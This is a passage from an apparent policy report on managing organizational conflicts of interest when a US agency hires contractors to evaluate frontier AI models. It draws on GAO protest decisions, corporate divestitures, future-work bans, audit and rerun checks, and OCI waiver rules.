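The same organizations do the testing in areas 1 to 4 either way, but Firm A, as prime, could influence all of it. Strict controls would reduce A's influence but also leave A with very little to do in those areas. The agency could get the same independence more simply by hiring E and F directly. A conflicted prime makes more sense in a case like *Alion*, where the prime can do most of the work itself without a conflict.

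Center E's team is clearly better, but the agency would have to go through E's sponsor, which might take longer than an ordinary award. E also cannot do the work in area 5, so it is a poor judge of whether D has done that work well.

E could still take over some of D's judgments. Inside Government Contracts describes a 2018 decision, *Visual Connections*, in which GAO accepted a subcontractor that would report other contractors' delays to the agency but not rate their performance. Similarly, D could run the tests and record the results while E wrote the finding. D would probably still have to choose the tests and draw out the model's abilities, so E's leadership limits the conflict to area 5 but does not remove it.

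Subcontractors can also bring conflicts that nobody noticed when forming the team. In *Safal Partners*, a 2019 decision that Inside Government Contracts also describes, the subcontractor WestEd had a separate contract to identify organizations that needed technical help, so it could recommend an organization and then earn money by helping it. The contracting officer learned of the potential conflict only from the protest. D could have a similar incentive if it recommended extra tests in area 5 and carried them out, so E or the agency should decide whether they are necessary.

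A subcontractor with no conflict at award may develop one later. In *A Square Group*, the conflicted subcontractor's purchase of another company became public after CMS had placed the order. GAO explained that an agency has to consider a corporate deal only if it knows before award that the deal is imminent and essentially certain. Firm F could therefore have no ties to X at award and belong to one of X's investors a month later. The contract should require F to report any planned sale and let the agency move the work if the buyer has a conflict.

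### When a sale ends a conflict

In area 5, every organization that can do the work has a conflict, so moving the work does not solve the problem. One of these organizations might instead be able to remove its conflict by selling a business or another interest, which is called divestiture. An article on Mondaq, a website that republishes law firms' briefings, calls divestiture "a severe step" that may be warranted because GAO has found firewalls within a company inadequate.

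Selling a business resolves a conflict only if the seller keeps no interest in it. GAO's *Greenleaf Construction Company, Inc* (2007) involved a $132 million contract to manage and sell homes for the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in Ohio and Michigan. The contractor had to oversee Lakeside Title, which handled closings in Ohio. Frank Chapman owned both Lakeside and the law firm that won the contract.

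Chapman sold Lakeside in June 2005, but the sale agreement let him keep receiving some of its profits. When HUD objected, Chapman and the buyer switched to a fixed price paid over time. HUD accepted this, but GAO did not. Chapman's firm might judge Lakeside leniently if a bad review could leave the buyer unable to make the remaining payments.

In October 2006, Chapman released the buyer from the unpaid balance, and both swore that all financial ties had ended. The contracting officer also checked for people with important roles at both companies, and one lawyer stopped representing Lakeside. Greenleaf, the losing bidder, argued that HUD should have looked for hidden payments, for example to Chapman's children. GAO upheld the award, holding that the officer could rely on the notarized documents because there was no specific reason to doubt them.

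Chapman needed 16 months and had to give up part of the sale price. The sale also left the law firm poorer. In an earlier round of the dispute, GAO had faulted HUD for counting Lakeside's resources when it judged that the law firm could afford to perform the contract. An officer who asks an evaluator to sell a business should therefore check that the remaining company can still do the evaluation.

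### Northrop Grumman and SAIC

Large defense contractors have also sold businesses partly because of OCI rules. Northrop Grumman decided to sell TASC, which advised the government on weapons and technology systems that other parts of Northrop competed to build, according to Washington Technology's *Northrop to sell TASC for $1.65 billion* (2009).

Northrop Grumman announced on November 8, 2009, that it would sell TASC to investors led by two private equity firms, General Atlantic and Kohlberg Kravis Roberts (Northrop Grumman 2009). The price was $1.65 billion in cash, roughly TASC's expected revenue for 2009. About 5,000 employees went with the business. Northrop completed the sale in December, according to MarineLink's *Northrop Grumman Q4 2009 Results*.

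Northrop sold its TASC unit in anticipation of how new conflict rules would affect its business. Congress had passed a law in May 2009 to tighten the rules for weapons programs, but companies did not yet know exactly what it would mean for them. Northrop's chief financial officer, James Palmer, said that the company had acted on "where we thought" its customers would go (Biesecker, 2009), while another contractor, L-3 Communications, was waiting for more clarity. *Northrop sells TASC unit for $1.65B* (Washington Examiner, 2009) therefore slightly overstated the case in reporting that the company was selling TASC to comply with the new rules.

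The sale closed quickly because Northrop had been preparing for more than a year. At the start of 2009, it had put all its advisory work into one unit, which made that work easier to sell.

The sale appears to meet the *Greenleaf* standard for a clean break. Northrop received cash, and its announcement mentions no remaining stake in TASC and no payment that depended on TASC's later success. Biesecker adds that neither private equity firm owned another business giving this kind of advice, but whether they owned businesses that built the systems is more relevant to an OCI. An AI evaluator sold to remove one conflict could similarly acquire another if its new owner held shares in the developer.

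SAIC, another large contractor, announced on August 30, 2012 that it would split in two. A technical services and information technology business with about $4 billion in revenue kept the SAIC name, while a $7 billion national security, health and engineering business became Leidos (SAIC, 2013). The split took effect on September 27, 2013, according to Geo Week News' *SAIC splits in two* (2013). SAIC's existing shareholders received shares in the new company, so there was no purchase price.

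Conflicts of interest were a large part of the reason for SAIC's split. Its chief executive, John Jumper, said the split would "eliminate the burden" of organizational conflicts of interest and give each company a larger market, according to Converge Digest. He also mentioned better cost structures. Tony Moraco, who was to run the new SAIC, said in Control Engineering's *SAIC Inc. announces split into SAIC and Leidos to better target services* that the company could now remove any perception of such conflicts. Both executives were promoting the deal, but their remarks suggest that SAIC had been losing business because of conflicts.

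The companies kept some ties at first. They began with largely the same shareholders, and SAIC (2013) disclosed that they had signed a Distribution Agreement two days before the split. Such agreements often cover shared services and unfinished contracts, so an officer should find out when those arrangements end. Common shareholders matter less in large public companies than in two small firms with one owner, because most shareholders of the public companies do not run either business. However, the executives do, and they may own shares in both for a while.

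By 2019 the split had made the two companies rivals. According to GAO, SAIC intervened against Leidos in the dispute over the Air Force's cloud contract. Leidos lost its bid because of a subcontractor's conflict, so the split had not protected it from new conflicts.

### What an AI evaluator could give up

Northrop and SAIC could divide their businesses because different people did the conflicting kinds of work. Firm A cannot, because the engineers who test X's models for X are the ones the agency wants, and they would go to the buyer if A sold that business. A could drop X as a client, but it would be giving up $12 million a year to win a single $2.4 million contract.

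Other evaluators have interests that they could give up more easily. The times below are rough estimates for a fairly small organization.

| Interest | How to end it | What could remain | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller agreement | Stop selling the model and end the agreement | Commissions from existing customers | One to six months |
| Shares in the developer | Sell them | Options, or a price that depends on the developer's later value | Days if the shares trade publicly, otherwise months |
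| Developer's shares in the evaluator | Buy them back or find another investor | Board seats or rights to information | Several months |
| Computing credits | Stop using them and pay another supplier | Other projects that still need the credits | Weeks, if the money is available |
| Consulting arm | Sell or close it | Installments from the buyer, or shared staff | Six months to more than a year |

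Leading developers release major models every few months, so if an evaluator needs a year to sell its consulting arm, the model the agency wanted to test may be out of date before the sale closes. The agency should not count on a promise to sell later, because the evaluator would still have the conflict throughout the testing. In *Greenleaf*, HUD's contracting officer considered Chapman's firm ineligible until it had resolved the conflict.

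A slow sale is still useful if the evaluator starts it before a particular contract comes up, as Northrop did. An agency that expects to buy evaluations every year could announce two years ahead which interests will disqualify an evaluator. Evaluators would then have time to find other investors and customers.

For area 5, Nonprofit D's credits look like the easiest interest to replace. Suppose D uses $600,000 of X's credits a year, and the evaluation needs $150,000 of computing. The agency could pay another supplier for that computing, which would add about 6% to the $2.4 million price. It generally could not use the contract to pay for D's unrelated research, so D would need $450,000 from donors or another supplier to stop depending on X altogether.

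If D found enough money to replace all of X's credits, its conflict grade might fall from moderate or serious to low or moderate. If it found only enough for the evaluation, X could still punish a bad report by cutting off the credits for D's other work, so the grade should hardly change.

### Barring future work

Even if D gave up its credits today, it might expect X to restore them after a favorable report. A limit on future contracting addresses such expectations. It covers the contractor's affiliates and applies to later work as either a prime contractor or a subcontractor.

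The codified FAR requires officers to limit a contractor's future work where appropriate but has no standard clause for doing so. The draft from DoD, GSA, and NASA would add one, with blanks for the nature and length of the limit. The officer would fill them in before award, after talking to the likely winner. The draft would also require a limit when a contractor has to use judgment and give advice that the hope of future work could bias. Many frontier AI evaluations would probably meet this test, because developers are likely customers for the same skills.

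An officer would need to adapt the clause for AI. Agencies mostly use these limits to keep a contractor out of later government competitions, but an AI evaluator is more likely to want private work from the developer. The draft clause refers to "future contractor activities", which seems broad enough to cover private work. The officer should remove any doubt by naming the developer and listing what the evaluator may not accept, including fees, credits and investment.

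Under the draft, the limit should last only as long as it takes to neutralize the conflict. The release of X's next model would be a bad end point, because X could then choose the date. A fixed date, such as one year after the final report, would be safer. By then the tested model will probably be out of date, but X may still hold an unfavorable report against the evaluator. A two-year limit would protect the evaluator's judgment better but cost the evaluator more.

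A limit that applies only to new business would do little about Firm A's conflict, because X is already its client. If the limit also stopped A from renewing its contract with X, A would probably not bid. The limit would therefore mostly affect organizations like Firm F, which have no ties to X and are the bidders the agency can least risk discouraging.

Suppose F thinks it has a 30% chance of winning $2 million a year in testing work from X, and it keeps 10% of its revenue as profit. A two-year ban on working for X would cost it $120,000 in expected profit. The area 4 contract would bring in $240,000 in profit, so F would still bid. If the ban covered four developers and F had the same prospects with each, it would expect to lose $480,000 and would be better off without the contract. The agency would have to pay F about $240,000 more, or 10% of the price, for F to break even.

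These figures may overstate F's loss, because F might be too small to serve four developers at once. They also leave out the experience and reputation that a young evaluator gets from working with a leading developer, which could be worth more than the profit. Still, they suggest that in a thin market the officer should bar only work for the developer under test. F could still work for X's rivals, who might welcome a harsh report on X, so it should have to disclose any negotiations with them.

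The defense cases show that companies will reorganize because of conflict restrictions. TASC's sale gave the government a large adviser that no longer belonged to a weapons builder. An agency with only one unconflicted evaluator for a test area has less room for such changes, because if that evaluator declines to bid, only conflicted ones remain.

The draft would also let the agency head waive an existing limit on future work, including at the request of a company that is subject to it only because of an affiliate. When reviewing such a request, the officer would consider the two companies' finances, management, exchange of information and overlapping work. Agencies should grant these waivers sparingly, because an evaluator that expects one may hope for the developer's business while it is still testing the developer's model.

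## Government checks on a conflicted evaluator's work

No unconflicted evaluator can do the work in area 5, so the agency may end up hiring a conflicted one. The agency can set the tests in advance, demand the raw data, rerun some results, hire a second evaluator and keep the final decision for its own staff. These checks make biased work harder to hide, but they don't reduce what Firm A stands to lose if Developer X takes offense.

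When a competitor protests, agencies often answer that the government makes the final decision, but on its own that is the weakest of these checks.

### Why the final decision is not enough

In GAO's *Safal Partners, Inc* (2019), WestEd, a subcontractor, had a conflict because it could recommend recipients of the Department of Education's charter-school grants for help and then be paid to help them. The order to provide that help was worth about $25.8 million.

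Before the award, the contracting officer relied on certifications from WestEd and the main contractor that they had no conflict. GAO held that this was not a meaningful examination. After the protest, the officer argued that WestEd could not send work to itself because the department made every final decision. Another official said that only new grant recipients, which WestEd had not monitored, would receive help. The statement of work did not include that limit, and the department later conceded that the official might have been confused.

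GAO sustained the protest. A contractor that gives an agency input can have a conflict even if the agency has other sources and makes the final decision. The same applies to an AI evaluation. Officials may decide whether X's model is dangerous, but they have to rely on Firm A's report. If Firm A never tried the attack that works, officials have no evidence to justify overruling the report.

The 2025 draft would let an officer rely on a bidder's disclosure unless other information contradicts it. This can be reconciled with the holding on certifications if the bidder discloses facts, such as its clients and what they pay, and the officer decides whether those facts amount to a conflict. The companies in *Safal Partners* had supplied only their own conclusion about whether a conflict existed.

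### What the Air Force did differently

The Air Force had a better answer in GAO's *Lockheed Martin Corporation* (2025). The Air Force wanted prototypes of a portable command post that connects to radars and other sensors. SAIC, one of five competitors, already had a contract to integrate CBC2, software that would become a key part of the command post. The Air Force expected whoever built the prototypes to advise it on the risks of combining CBC2 with the command post, so SAIC might have to advise on its own product.

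The Air Force had chosen SAIC in 2024, at a price of about $293 million. After Lockheed and another bidder protested, the Air Force agreed to make a new decision and investigated all five companies for conflicts. The contracting officer reviewed SAIC's duties under the software contract and found "at least a perception" that SAIC might favor its own product.

The officer then relied on two protections. First, the Air Force kept technical direction and final approval, and its engineering plan included six design reviews that would serve as "decision gates". Second, under a change to the purchase, the Air Force would supply the CBC2 software and would not count it as meeting any particular requirement, so SAIC could not use it to improve its bid.

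Lockheed protested again and cited *Safal Partners*. GAO denied the protest because the Air Force had studied SAIC's responsibilities and explained how it would check the advice independently, rather than relying on government control alone.

The decision is weaker evidence that such checks work. GAO considered only whether the officer's conclusion was reasonable, and it ruled before the Air Force had made its new choice of builder, so nobody yet knew whether six reviews would catch biased advice. The Air Force may not have been sure it would win, since it signed a waiver a week before the ruling.

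Less than six weeks later, GAO sustained the protest in *DirectViz*, where the Army had also cited government approval of advice from its contractor, Peraton. The Army had also argued that separate offices administered Peraton's two contracts, but GAO considered this irrelevant. Comparing the two decisions, Inside Government Contracts concludes that final government approval is generally not enough by itself but can be part of a broader plan.

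An officer who wants to rely on government checks should therefore write down what they are and why they would work. For Firm A in area 5, the difference might look like this:

| Subject | Weak entry in the file | Stronger entry |
|---|---|---|
| The conflict | Firm A certifies that it has none. | The officer compares Firm A's contract with X and the area 5 work statement, task by task. |
| Room for bias | Firm A has a good reputation. | Firm A could help X by giving up on an attack too early. |
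| Oversight | The agency makes all final decisions. | Two specialists from a national laboratory review the test list in week 2 and the logs in weeks 6 and 10, and can order more attempts. |
| Changes to the purchase | None | The agency sets the minimum number of attempts and the scoring rules. |
| Remaining risk | None | The specialists may not think of a method that Firm A also missed. |

### Fixing the tests and collecting the evidence

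The draft from DoD, GSA, and NASA suggests writing work statements that do not require subjective judgment. Before an AI evaluation starts, the agency would set the tasks, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts, the computing power for each attempt, the scoring rules, and the threshold for a dangerous result. Otherwise, Firm A could see four successes in thirty attempts and then set the threshold at five.

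A serious drawback of fixed tests is that a model may fail a scripted attack but succeed once an engineer notices that the attack nearly worked and changes the instructions. The agency is hiring Firm A largely for its engineers' skill at this. The agency could treat the fixed tests as a minimum, let the engineers go beyond them, and have them report the extra results separately. The minimum would keep Firm A from doing too little, and the agency could see from the separate results which successes took unrealistic effort.

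Someone without a stake in the result has to write the tests, because Firm A can still favor X if it writes them. The agency should also keep the tests secret from X, which could otherwise train its model to do well on them.

The agency should require Firm A to hand over a record of every attempt, including those it abandoned, with the model's full answers, the settings and the scoring notes. Daily delivery is better than a single delivery with the final report because it gives Firm A less opportunity to leave out awkward results.

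A clerk can count the attempts and compare them with usage records from the computers that ran the model. But if those computers belong to X, both sets of records come from companies that would prefer a reassuring result. An agency that itself arranges access to the model can use its own account and keep the usage records.

### Rerunning a sample

Suppose Firm A reports 1,000 test results in area 5 and a share *p* of them are wrong. Agency staff choose *n* results at random and repeat them. If a rerun always exposes a wrong result, the chance of catching at least one is:

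1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For a 90% chance, *n* must be at least ln(0.1) / ln(1 − *p*). The table assumes that each rerun costs $2,000 in staff time and computing.

| Share of results that are wrong | Reruns for a 90% chance of catching one | Cost | Share of the $2.4 million price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | $44,000 | 1.8% |
| 5% | 45 | $90,000 | 3.8% |
| 2% | 114 | $228,000 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 230 | $460,000 | 19.2% |

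The formula slightly overstates the number of reruns needed for a set of 1,000, because staff would not pick the same result twice. A bigger problem is that models often respond differently to the same instructions. If 5% of results are wrong and a rerun exposes a wrong result only half the time, the agency needs 91 reruns instead of 45. Staff can avoid this variation by rescoring the saved answers, but that catches only scoring mistakes.

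Staff should look at whom the evaluator's mistakes help, because a single mistake does not show bias. If honest mistakes are equally likely to help or hurt X, six out of six mistakes would favor X only about 1.6% of the time. Finding that pattern would be a good reason to check the rest of the results.

The agency cannot discover missing tests by rerunning the ones Firm A ran. Suppose all 1,000 results are accurate, but the model could have broken into the power company's network by a method Firm A didn't test. The agency could rerun every test and find no errors.

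Reruns are nearly as weak a check when Firm A stops testing too soon. Suppose an attack works 5% of the time. Firm A would have only a 14% chance of seeing it work at least once in three attempts, and would need 45 attempts for a 90% chance. If Firm A made three attempts and all failed, the agency's three reruns would probably fail too, and the agency would confirm a report that was true but misleading.

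### A second evaluator with the opposite interest

A second evaluator could try the tests that Firm A left out. The DoD, GSA, and NASA draft also suggests getting advice from more than one contractor so that the agency does not depend on any single one. For area 5, Nonprofit D and Firm C would be poor choices because they too have reasons to favor X. They could catch Firm A's honest mistakes, but if they agreed that the model was safe, all three might be wrong because they favor X.

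Firm B, X's rival, is more useful. The two firms' biases may not cancel out, so the agency should look at where their findings agree and disagree instead of averaging them.

| Firm A's finding | Firm B's finding | How the agency could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Dangerous | Give the finding a lot of weight, since Firm A reported it against its client's interest. |
| Not dangerous | Dangerous | Ask Firm B to repeat the attack in front of agency staff. |
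| Dangerous | Not dangerous | Ask Firm A to repeat the attack, and check whether Firm B's own model has the same weakness. |
| Not dangerous | Not dangerous | Take some reassurance, but less if Firm B had poor access or wants a lenient standard for its own model. |

Neither firm should see the other's results before it submits its own. Otherwise Firm A could prepare excuses for anything Firm B found, and Firm B could concentrate on small faults in Firm A's report.

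X will probably object to letting a competitor study an unreleased model. Firm B could instead write attacks for agency staff to run. It would then never use the model itself, but it also could not adjust an attack that nearly worked.

The agency could pay Firm B $400,000 to attempt only the dangerous tasks on which Firm A reported failure, rather than pay for a second full evaluation. A success would be easy to verify by repeating it. The fee should be flat, because a bonus for each success would add to Firm B's existing reason to exaggerate.

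### Checking work that the agency could not do itself

Government checks are least reliable when the agency hired a firm because its own staff lacked the expertise. The Air Force was able to give technical direction on its command post. An agency with no AI specialists could schedule the same six reviews, but its staff might approve whatever Firm A submitted.

Some checks are still within its reach, because they need only care and a few basic technical skills.

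| Check | Who can do it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness of the logs | A careful clerk | Tests that were never on the list |
| Reruns | A technician with access to the model | Anything Firm A did not try |
| Disagreement between evaluators | A generalist who can organize a demonstration | Dangers that both firms overlooked or preferred to ignore |
| Choice of tests | A peer, meaning someone with skills close to Firm A's | Methods unknown to the peer |
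| Effort to draw out the model's abilities | A peer who reads the logs and can order more attempts | Ideas that come only from working with the model for weeks |
| Interpretation | A peer who also understands the real-world threat | Bias in the evidence itself |

Firm A has the most opportunity to help X in the last three rows, where the agency needs a peer to check the work. But if the agency had a peer with enough time, that person could do the evaluation instead of Firm A.

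Reviewing tests takes less time than running them, so a specialist at CAISI or a national laboratory who cannot spare four months for testing might spare two weeks to read the logs and ask why Firm A stopped after three attempts. The reviewer also needs a conflict check, because a scientist who hopes to work for X has some of the same reasons as Firm A to be lenient.

The agency could also test Firm A on a known case. Suppose a government laboratory has already found, but not published, a way to make one of X's older models do something dangerous. The agency could ask Firm A to evaluate that model without revealing the finding. If Firm A missed the problem, the agency would have a reason to doubt its skill or effort. A pass would be less informative, because Firm A might guess that it was being tested and work harder than usual.

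For area 5, reruns would cost $90,000, Firm B $400,000 and two outside reviewers perhaps $80,000, for a total of $570,000, or about 24% of the price. Together, these measures might lower Firm A's conflict from severe to serious. The reviewers cost the least but are probably the most important. If the agency cannot name anyone who would notice that Firm A had stopped too soon, it should leave the grade at severe.

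This matters more under the draft than now. An agency with "sufficient oversight controls" could accept the remaining risk as manageable, which would give officers a reason to count weak checks as strong.

### Putting the plan into the contract

A mitigation plan can also fail after the award, when the firm gains new clients or nobody follows up on its promises. The 2025 draft would attach the approved plan to the contract and require the contracting officer's written approval for any change. That would prevent the problem in *Steel Point*, where nothing showed that Deloitte's old promise of recusal had become part of its contract.

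The clauses are not in force, and the FAR overhaul seems unlikely to add them soon. They would go into Part 3, where the changes proposed in June 2026 are primarily stylistic, according to Wiley Rein's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). Contracting officers will have to write their own terms or borrow them. DoD, GSA, and NASA noted in 2025 that some agencies already had comparable terms, including the Department of Homeland Security on mitigation plans and the Department of Energy on disclosure.

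The draft is a good starting point, but some of its terms suit long contracts better than AI evaluations.

| Term in the draft | Problem for an AI evaluation | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Bidders disclose relevant interests from the past twelve months, as well as current and planned ones | A large job for X that ended thirteen months ago could go unmentioned | Ask about the past four years |
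| The contractor reports a new or newly discovered conflict within 5 days | The law may require secrecy, for instance about a merger | Ask for disclosure as soon as the law allows, and check the work done in between |
| The contractor proposes an updated plan within 30 days of a relevant change | Thirty days is most of a six-week evaluation | Require an update within 5 days, and pause the affected tests |
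| The contractor reports its own breaches of the plan | A firm that hides a bad result may also hide a breach | Add unannounced audits by someone outside the firm |
| The government may review how the contractor carries out the plan | The draft sets no schedule, so a busy agency may never do it | Put dates and a named reviewer in the contract |

An audit should cover more than the firewall. The auditor could check payroll records against the approved staff list, look for messages between Firm A's engineers and X, and compare early drafts of the report with the final one. Firm A may have good reasons to change a draft, but it should be able to explain why "succeeded with some help" became "did not succeed independently".

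The draft would let the officer terminate a contract if the parties cannot acceptably resolve a newly reported conflict. This threat is weak when few firms can do the work, because the agency could lose its only evaluation. Daily delivery of the raw data also reduces that risk, since another team could continue from the work already done.

A bad performance rating is a milder penalty. In *Visual Connections*, GAO noted that New Wave, the contractor reporting other firms' delays, could receive a bad rating for inaccurate reports, according to Inside Government Contracts. GAO treated this as a reason for New Wave to be accurate. The prospect of a bad rating would restrain Firm A less, because Firm A has $12 million a year at stake with X and may not expect many government contracts.

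### When to reopen the decision

The contract should list the events that require the officer to look at the conflict again. Otherwise, a busy officer may find it easier to decide that each change is too small to matter. For Firm A, the list could include:

- a new contract with X, or a large increase in what X pays
- an investment in Firm A by X or one of its rivals
- job talks between X and anyone on the testing team
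- a breach of the firewall, or an attempt by X to influence the findings
- an order to test another model

The last item matters if the agency signs one broad contract and then orders evaluations as new models appear, because a firm with no tie to X could depend heavily on the developer of the next model. Under the draft, the officer would have to consider conflicts again before each order. The draft would also require a new review when another company takes over the contract, for example by buying the evaluator.

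Other problems may appear only during the work. Logs might arrive late or with gaps, or Firm A might make fewer attempts on the most dangerous tasks than on the harmless ones. X might comment on a result before the agency has received it. Any of these could have an innocent cause, so the officer should ask for an explanation and check it against the raw data before accusing anyone.

If the explanation is poor, the agency can order more attempts, expand Firm B's assignment or give the remaining tests to someone else. It should also recheck results it has already accepted. For example, if an engineer began job talks with X in week 3, replacing that person in week 8 does not address the tests run during the five weeks in between.

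Protest decisions are weak evidence of whether agencies carry out these checks, because GAO usually rules on what an agency plans to do, not what it later did. Inspectors general, who have examined conflicts among Medicare contractors, are better placed to find out. Until an agency can show that it has completed such reviews itself, an officer should give little weight to a mitigation plan that depends on future monitoring.

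## Requesting and granting a waiver

When safeguards cannot reduce an evaluator's conflict to an acceptable level, the agency can still hire the evaluator by waiving the OCI rules. A waiver removes the legal obstacle to the award but leaves the bias in place. For example, if the agency waives Nonprofit D's conflict in area 5, D will still depend just as much on Developer X's computing credits.

### What FAR 9.503 asks for

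Under the codified rule, *9.503 Waiver*, "the agency head or a designee" may grant a waiver. The agency head may not delegate this power below the head of the contracting activity, so a contracting officer can ask for a waiver but not grant one. This protection is modest, because the head of the contracting activity runs the office seeking the contract.

The waiver power covers only "any general rule or procedure of this subpart", meaning the OCI rules. A waiver cannot excuse a violation of another law or release an evaluator from a confidentiality agreement it signed with a developer.

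To grant the waiver, the official must determine that applying the rule "in a particular situation would not be in the Government's interest". Read strictly, this test concerns the harm from enforcing the rule, not the merits of the firm receiving the waiver. In area 5, enforcing the rule could exclude firms A, B, C and D and leave the agency with no evaluation. The words "in a particular situation" also make it hard to justify a standing waiver covering one evaluator for every model an agency may want to test.

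The FAR does not define "the Government's interest." *GAO Upholds Low Agency Bar to Waive OCI*, a post on the small-contractor blog SmallGovCon, criticizes both the regulation and GAO for not explaining what meets that test.

The request must be in writing and "set forth the extent of the conflict". It does not have to explain why mitigation would fail, how the agency will check the work or when the waiver will end. An officer could probably comply with a single page that describes D's credits and adds a sentence on how much the agency needs the test.

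An agency still needs the waiver when a purchase is urgent. Crowell's *For Iraq War Items Sole Source Award, COFC Grants Limited Injunctive Relief* (2004) describes a purchase of kits to protect helicopters in Iraq from sand. The government skipped competition, citing urgent and compelling circumstances, and directed some of the work to a subcontractor that held an advisory contract for the same system. The Court of Federal Claims found this violated the OCI rules, even though the subcontractor had not yet done any work on the system under its advisory contract. A justification for skipping competition is a separate document from an OCI waiver, and an agency that hires its only available evaluator without competition may need both.

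### What individual agencies add

Some agencies ask for more in their own supplements to the FAR. The table compares Interior's *Subpart 1409.5*, Labor's *Subpart 2909.5*, Agriculture's *409.503 Waiver*, the EPA's *1509.503 Waiver* and the Energy Department's *909.503 Waiver*.

| Agency | Who may waive | What the supplement adds |
|---|---|---|
| Interior | Director of the department's central acquisition office | The request names the rule, weighs the benefits and drawbacks for both sides, and explains why the agency cannot avoid, neutralize or mitigate the conflict. It goes through the department's lawyers. |
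| Labor | Senior procurement executive | The same contents as Interior, plus an opinion from the department's lawyers |
| Agriculture | Head of the contracting activity, who may not delegate | The same contents as Interior, plus advice of counsel |
| EPA | Head of the contracting activity | Consultation with an assistant general counsel |
| Energy | Head of the contracting activity | Nothing |

The requirement to explain why other remedies fail is the most useful addition in a thin market. Under Interior's text, an officer who wanted to hire D would have to say why Center E could not learn the work in time and why the agency could not wait.

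These supplements may no longer bind the agencies that wrote them. Interior's was still in the codified regulations in late January 2026, according to *1409.503 Waiver* on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal rules. On May 18, Interior adopted the overhauled Part 9 through a deviation. In June, the head of contracting at Interior's Bureau of Indian Affairs signed a waiver, and GAO's *Goldbelt Nighthawk, LLC* (2026) described that official as authorized to do so. Under the supplement, the official could only have requested one. Interior may have dropped the supplement or delegated the power, but GAO did not discuss which.

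Labor has issued a newer text. Under that text, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *2909.503 Waiver*, the senior procurement executive consults the agency head about every request. The version on the government's acquisition website lacks this step. That website also has the Agriculture, EPA and Energy texts, but a deviation could have replaced any of them. The Department of Energy (2026) has published its own copy of the overhauled Part 9, dated April 2026. An officer should ask counsel which text applies, and can answer the older and stricter questions even if the agency no longer has to.

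### Waivers that survived a protest

In September 2012, the Marine Corps chose Jacobs Technology to support its classified network at five bases. Jacobs also advised the Marine Corps office in charge of network programs. In GAO's *AT&T Government Solutions, Inc* (2013), AT&T, a losing bidder, argued that Jacobs might have seen budgets and technical requirements through that work, and that holding both roles could bias its advice.

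The Marine Corps investigated after the protest was filed and found no conflict. On January 18, 2013, a GAO attorney told the parties that GAO would probably sustain the protest because the Corps had not meaningfully considered the issue. The Corps declined to take corrective action. Ten days later, three days before GAO's 100-day deadline to decide the protest, the head of the contracting activity waived "any and all residual OCI concerns". GAO dismissed the protest as academic because the disputed rules no longer applied to the purchase.

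The waiver cited expected savings, the harm of disrupting the network and a thin market, which it described as "the limited market of qualified sources that would result" from other approaches. Five companies had bid for the work, but GAO did not ask how many of the other four could have done it.

Walsh (2013), a partner at Wiley Rein, writes in *"Waive" Goodbye to OCIs?* that before *AT&T*, GAO had often told agencies that lost OCI protests that they could consider a waiver, but agencies had "shied away" from doing so. Walsh wondered whether other agencies would follow the Marine Corps.

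US Special Operations Command did so in another dispute over an award to Jacobs, described in GAO's *CACI, Inc.-Federal; General Dynamics One Source, LLC* (2018). The command had combined several information technology contracts into one order and chosen Jacobs at $778.6 million. General Dynamics's bid was less than $3 million higher. Jacobs already managed technology services for the command, which gave it access to information about the other contractors' performance. A clause in its existing contract treated this work as creating an OCI and barred Jacobs from a list of related contracts.

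The command investigated and concluded that Jacobs had no disqualifying conflict, but waived the rules anyway in July 2017, before it confirmed the award. After new protests, it signed a supplemental waiver in October that listed 16 specific matters, including Jacobs's attendance at weekly planning meetings and its staff's desks near a senior office, and ended with a catch-all. The contracting officer reasoned that a waiver would increase competition, keep an experienced contractor eligible and avoid further investigation.

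Lynch and Wierzba, in *GAO Lets Stand an Agency's OCI Waivers in Face of a Multi-Prong Challenge*, summarize the arguments that failed. Lynch, a lawyer at Crowell & Moring, had represented AT&T in the Marine Corps case. GAO held that:

- The command could waive a conflict without admitting that it existed.
- The waiver could stand even if the investigation was poor, because it rested on a separate finding about the government's interest.
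- The FAR leaves that interest to the agency's discretion, so the protesters' disagreement was not enough.
- The command could waive the clause that made Jacobs ineligible.
- The command could act after the award, because FAR 9.503 has no deadline and lets an agency waive the timing rules too.

The holding on poor investigations is the most worrying for AI evaluation. If the officer overlooked a consulting deal between D and X, the official who signed the waiver would accept a risk that nobody had described. The command's wish to avoid more investigation is also a weak reason, since an agency could give it in almost any case it had already investigated.

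The waiver did not resolve CACI's claim that the command had violated the Procurement Integrity Act, which protects bidders' confidential information. GAO considered that claim separately and dismissed it as late.

GAO's *Accenture Federal Services, LLC* (2023) involved a kind of bias that could easily arise in AI testing. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) chose Deloitte at $343.4 million over Accenture at $372.2 million to support its personnel office. Only these two of 44 eligible companies bid, so the market was thin in practice. Deloitte could recommend technology changes that it would then carry out under another TSA order, much as an AI evaluator might recommend extra tests that it would be paid to run.

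TSA's contracting officer saw no conflict because TSA would decide which changes to adopt. GAO's attorneys questioned this reasoning in a call on February 7, 2023, and the head of TSA's contracting activity signed a waiver on February 24. The waiver listed Accenture's allegations without confirming or denying them. Its stated reasons were that the contract was the "backbone" of TSA's ability to do its job and that delay would be costly. GAO checked whether the waiver was in writing, described the extent of the conflict and carried the right official's signature. Accenture lost because the waiver met all three requirements.

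The Bureau of Indian Affairs waiver followed the same course. The bureau had given a $36.6 million technology support order to CyberStar, which also advised the bureau on technology planning. Goldbelt, the previous contractor, alleged biased ground rules and unequal access to information. On June 18, 2026, a GAO attorney raised concerns about the bureau's investigation. The waiver came six days later, and GAO dismissed the conflict claims in July. Goldbelt did not argue that the waiver was defective.

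In the Marine Corps, TSA and Bureau of Indian Affairs disputes, each agency insisted there was no conflict until a GAO attorney expressed doubt, then waived the rules within 17 days. Those waivers look more like a way to keep an award than a considered decision to accept a bias. The agencies may have believed the risk was small, but none had weighed it as a real risk before the protest.

Other recent protests ended the same way. In 2024, GAO dismissed ManTech's conflict claims against Maximus because TSA had waived the conflicts (*ManTech Advanced Systems International, Inc*). Defense One's *MAG Aerospace loses protest in $96M Army contract* (2026) reports that the Army later signed a waiver for ManTech while MAG Aerospace was protesting ManTech's $96.5 million network support contract, and that GAO dismissed MAG's claims about all three types of conflict as moot.

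### Why so little stands in the way

GAO's review is narrow partly because the FAR lets the agency decide what serves the government's interest and gives GAO no standard for judging that decision. Once an agency has validly waived the OCI rules, GAO also has none left to enforce.

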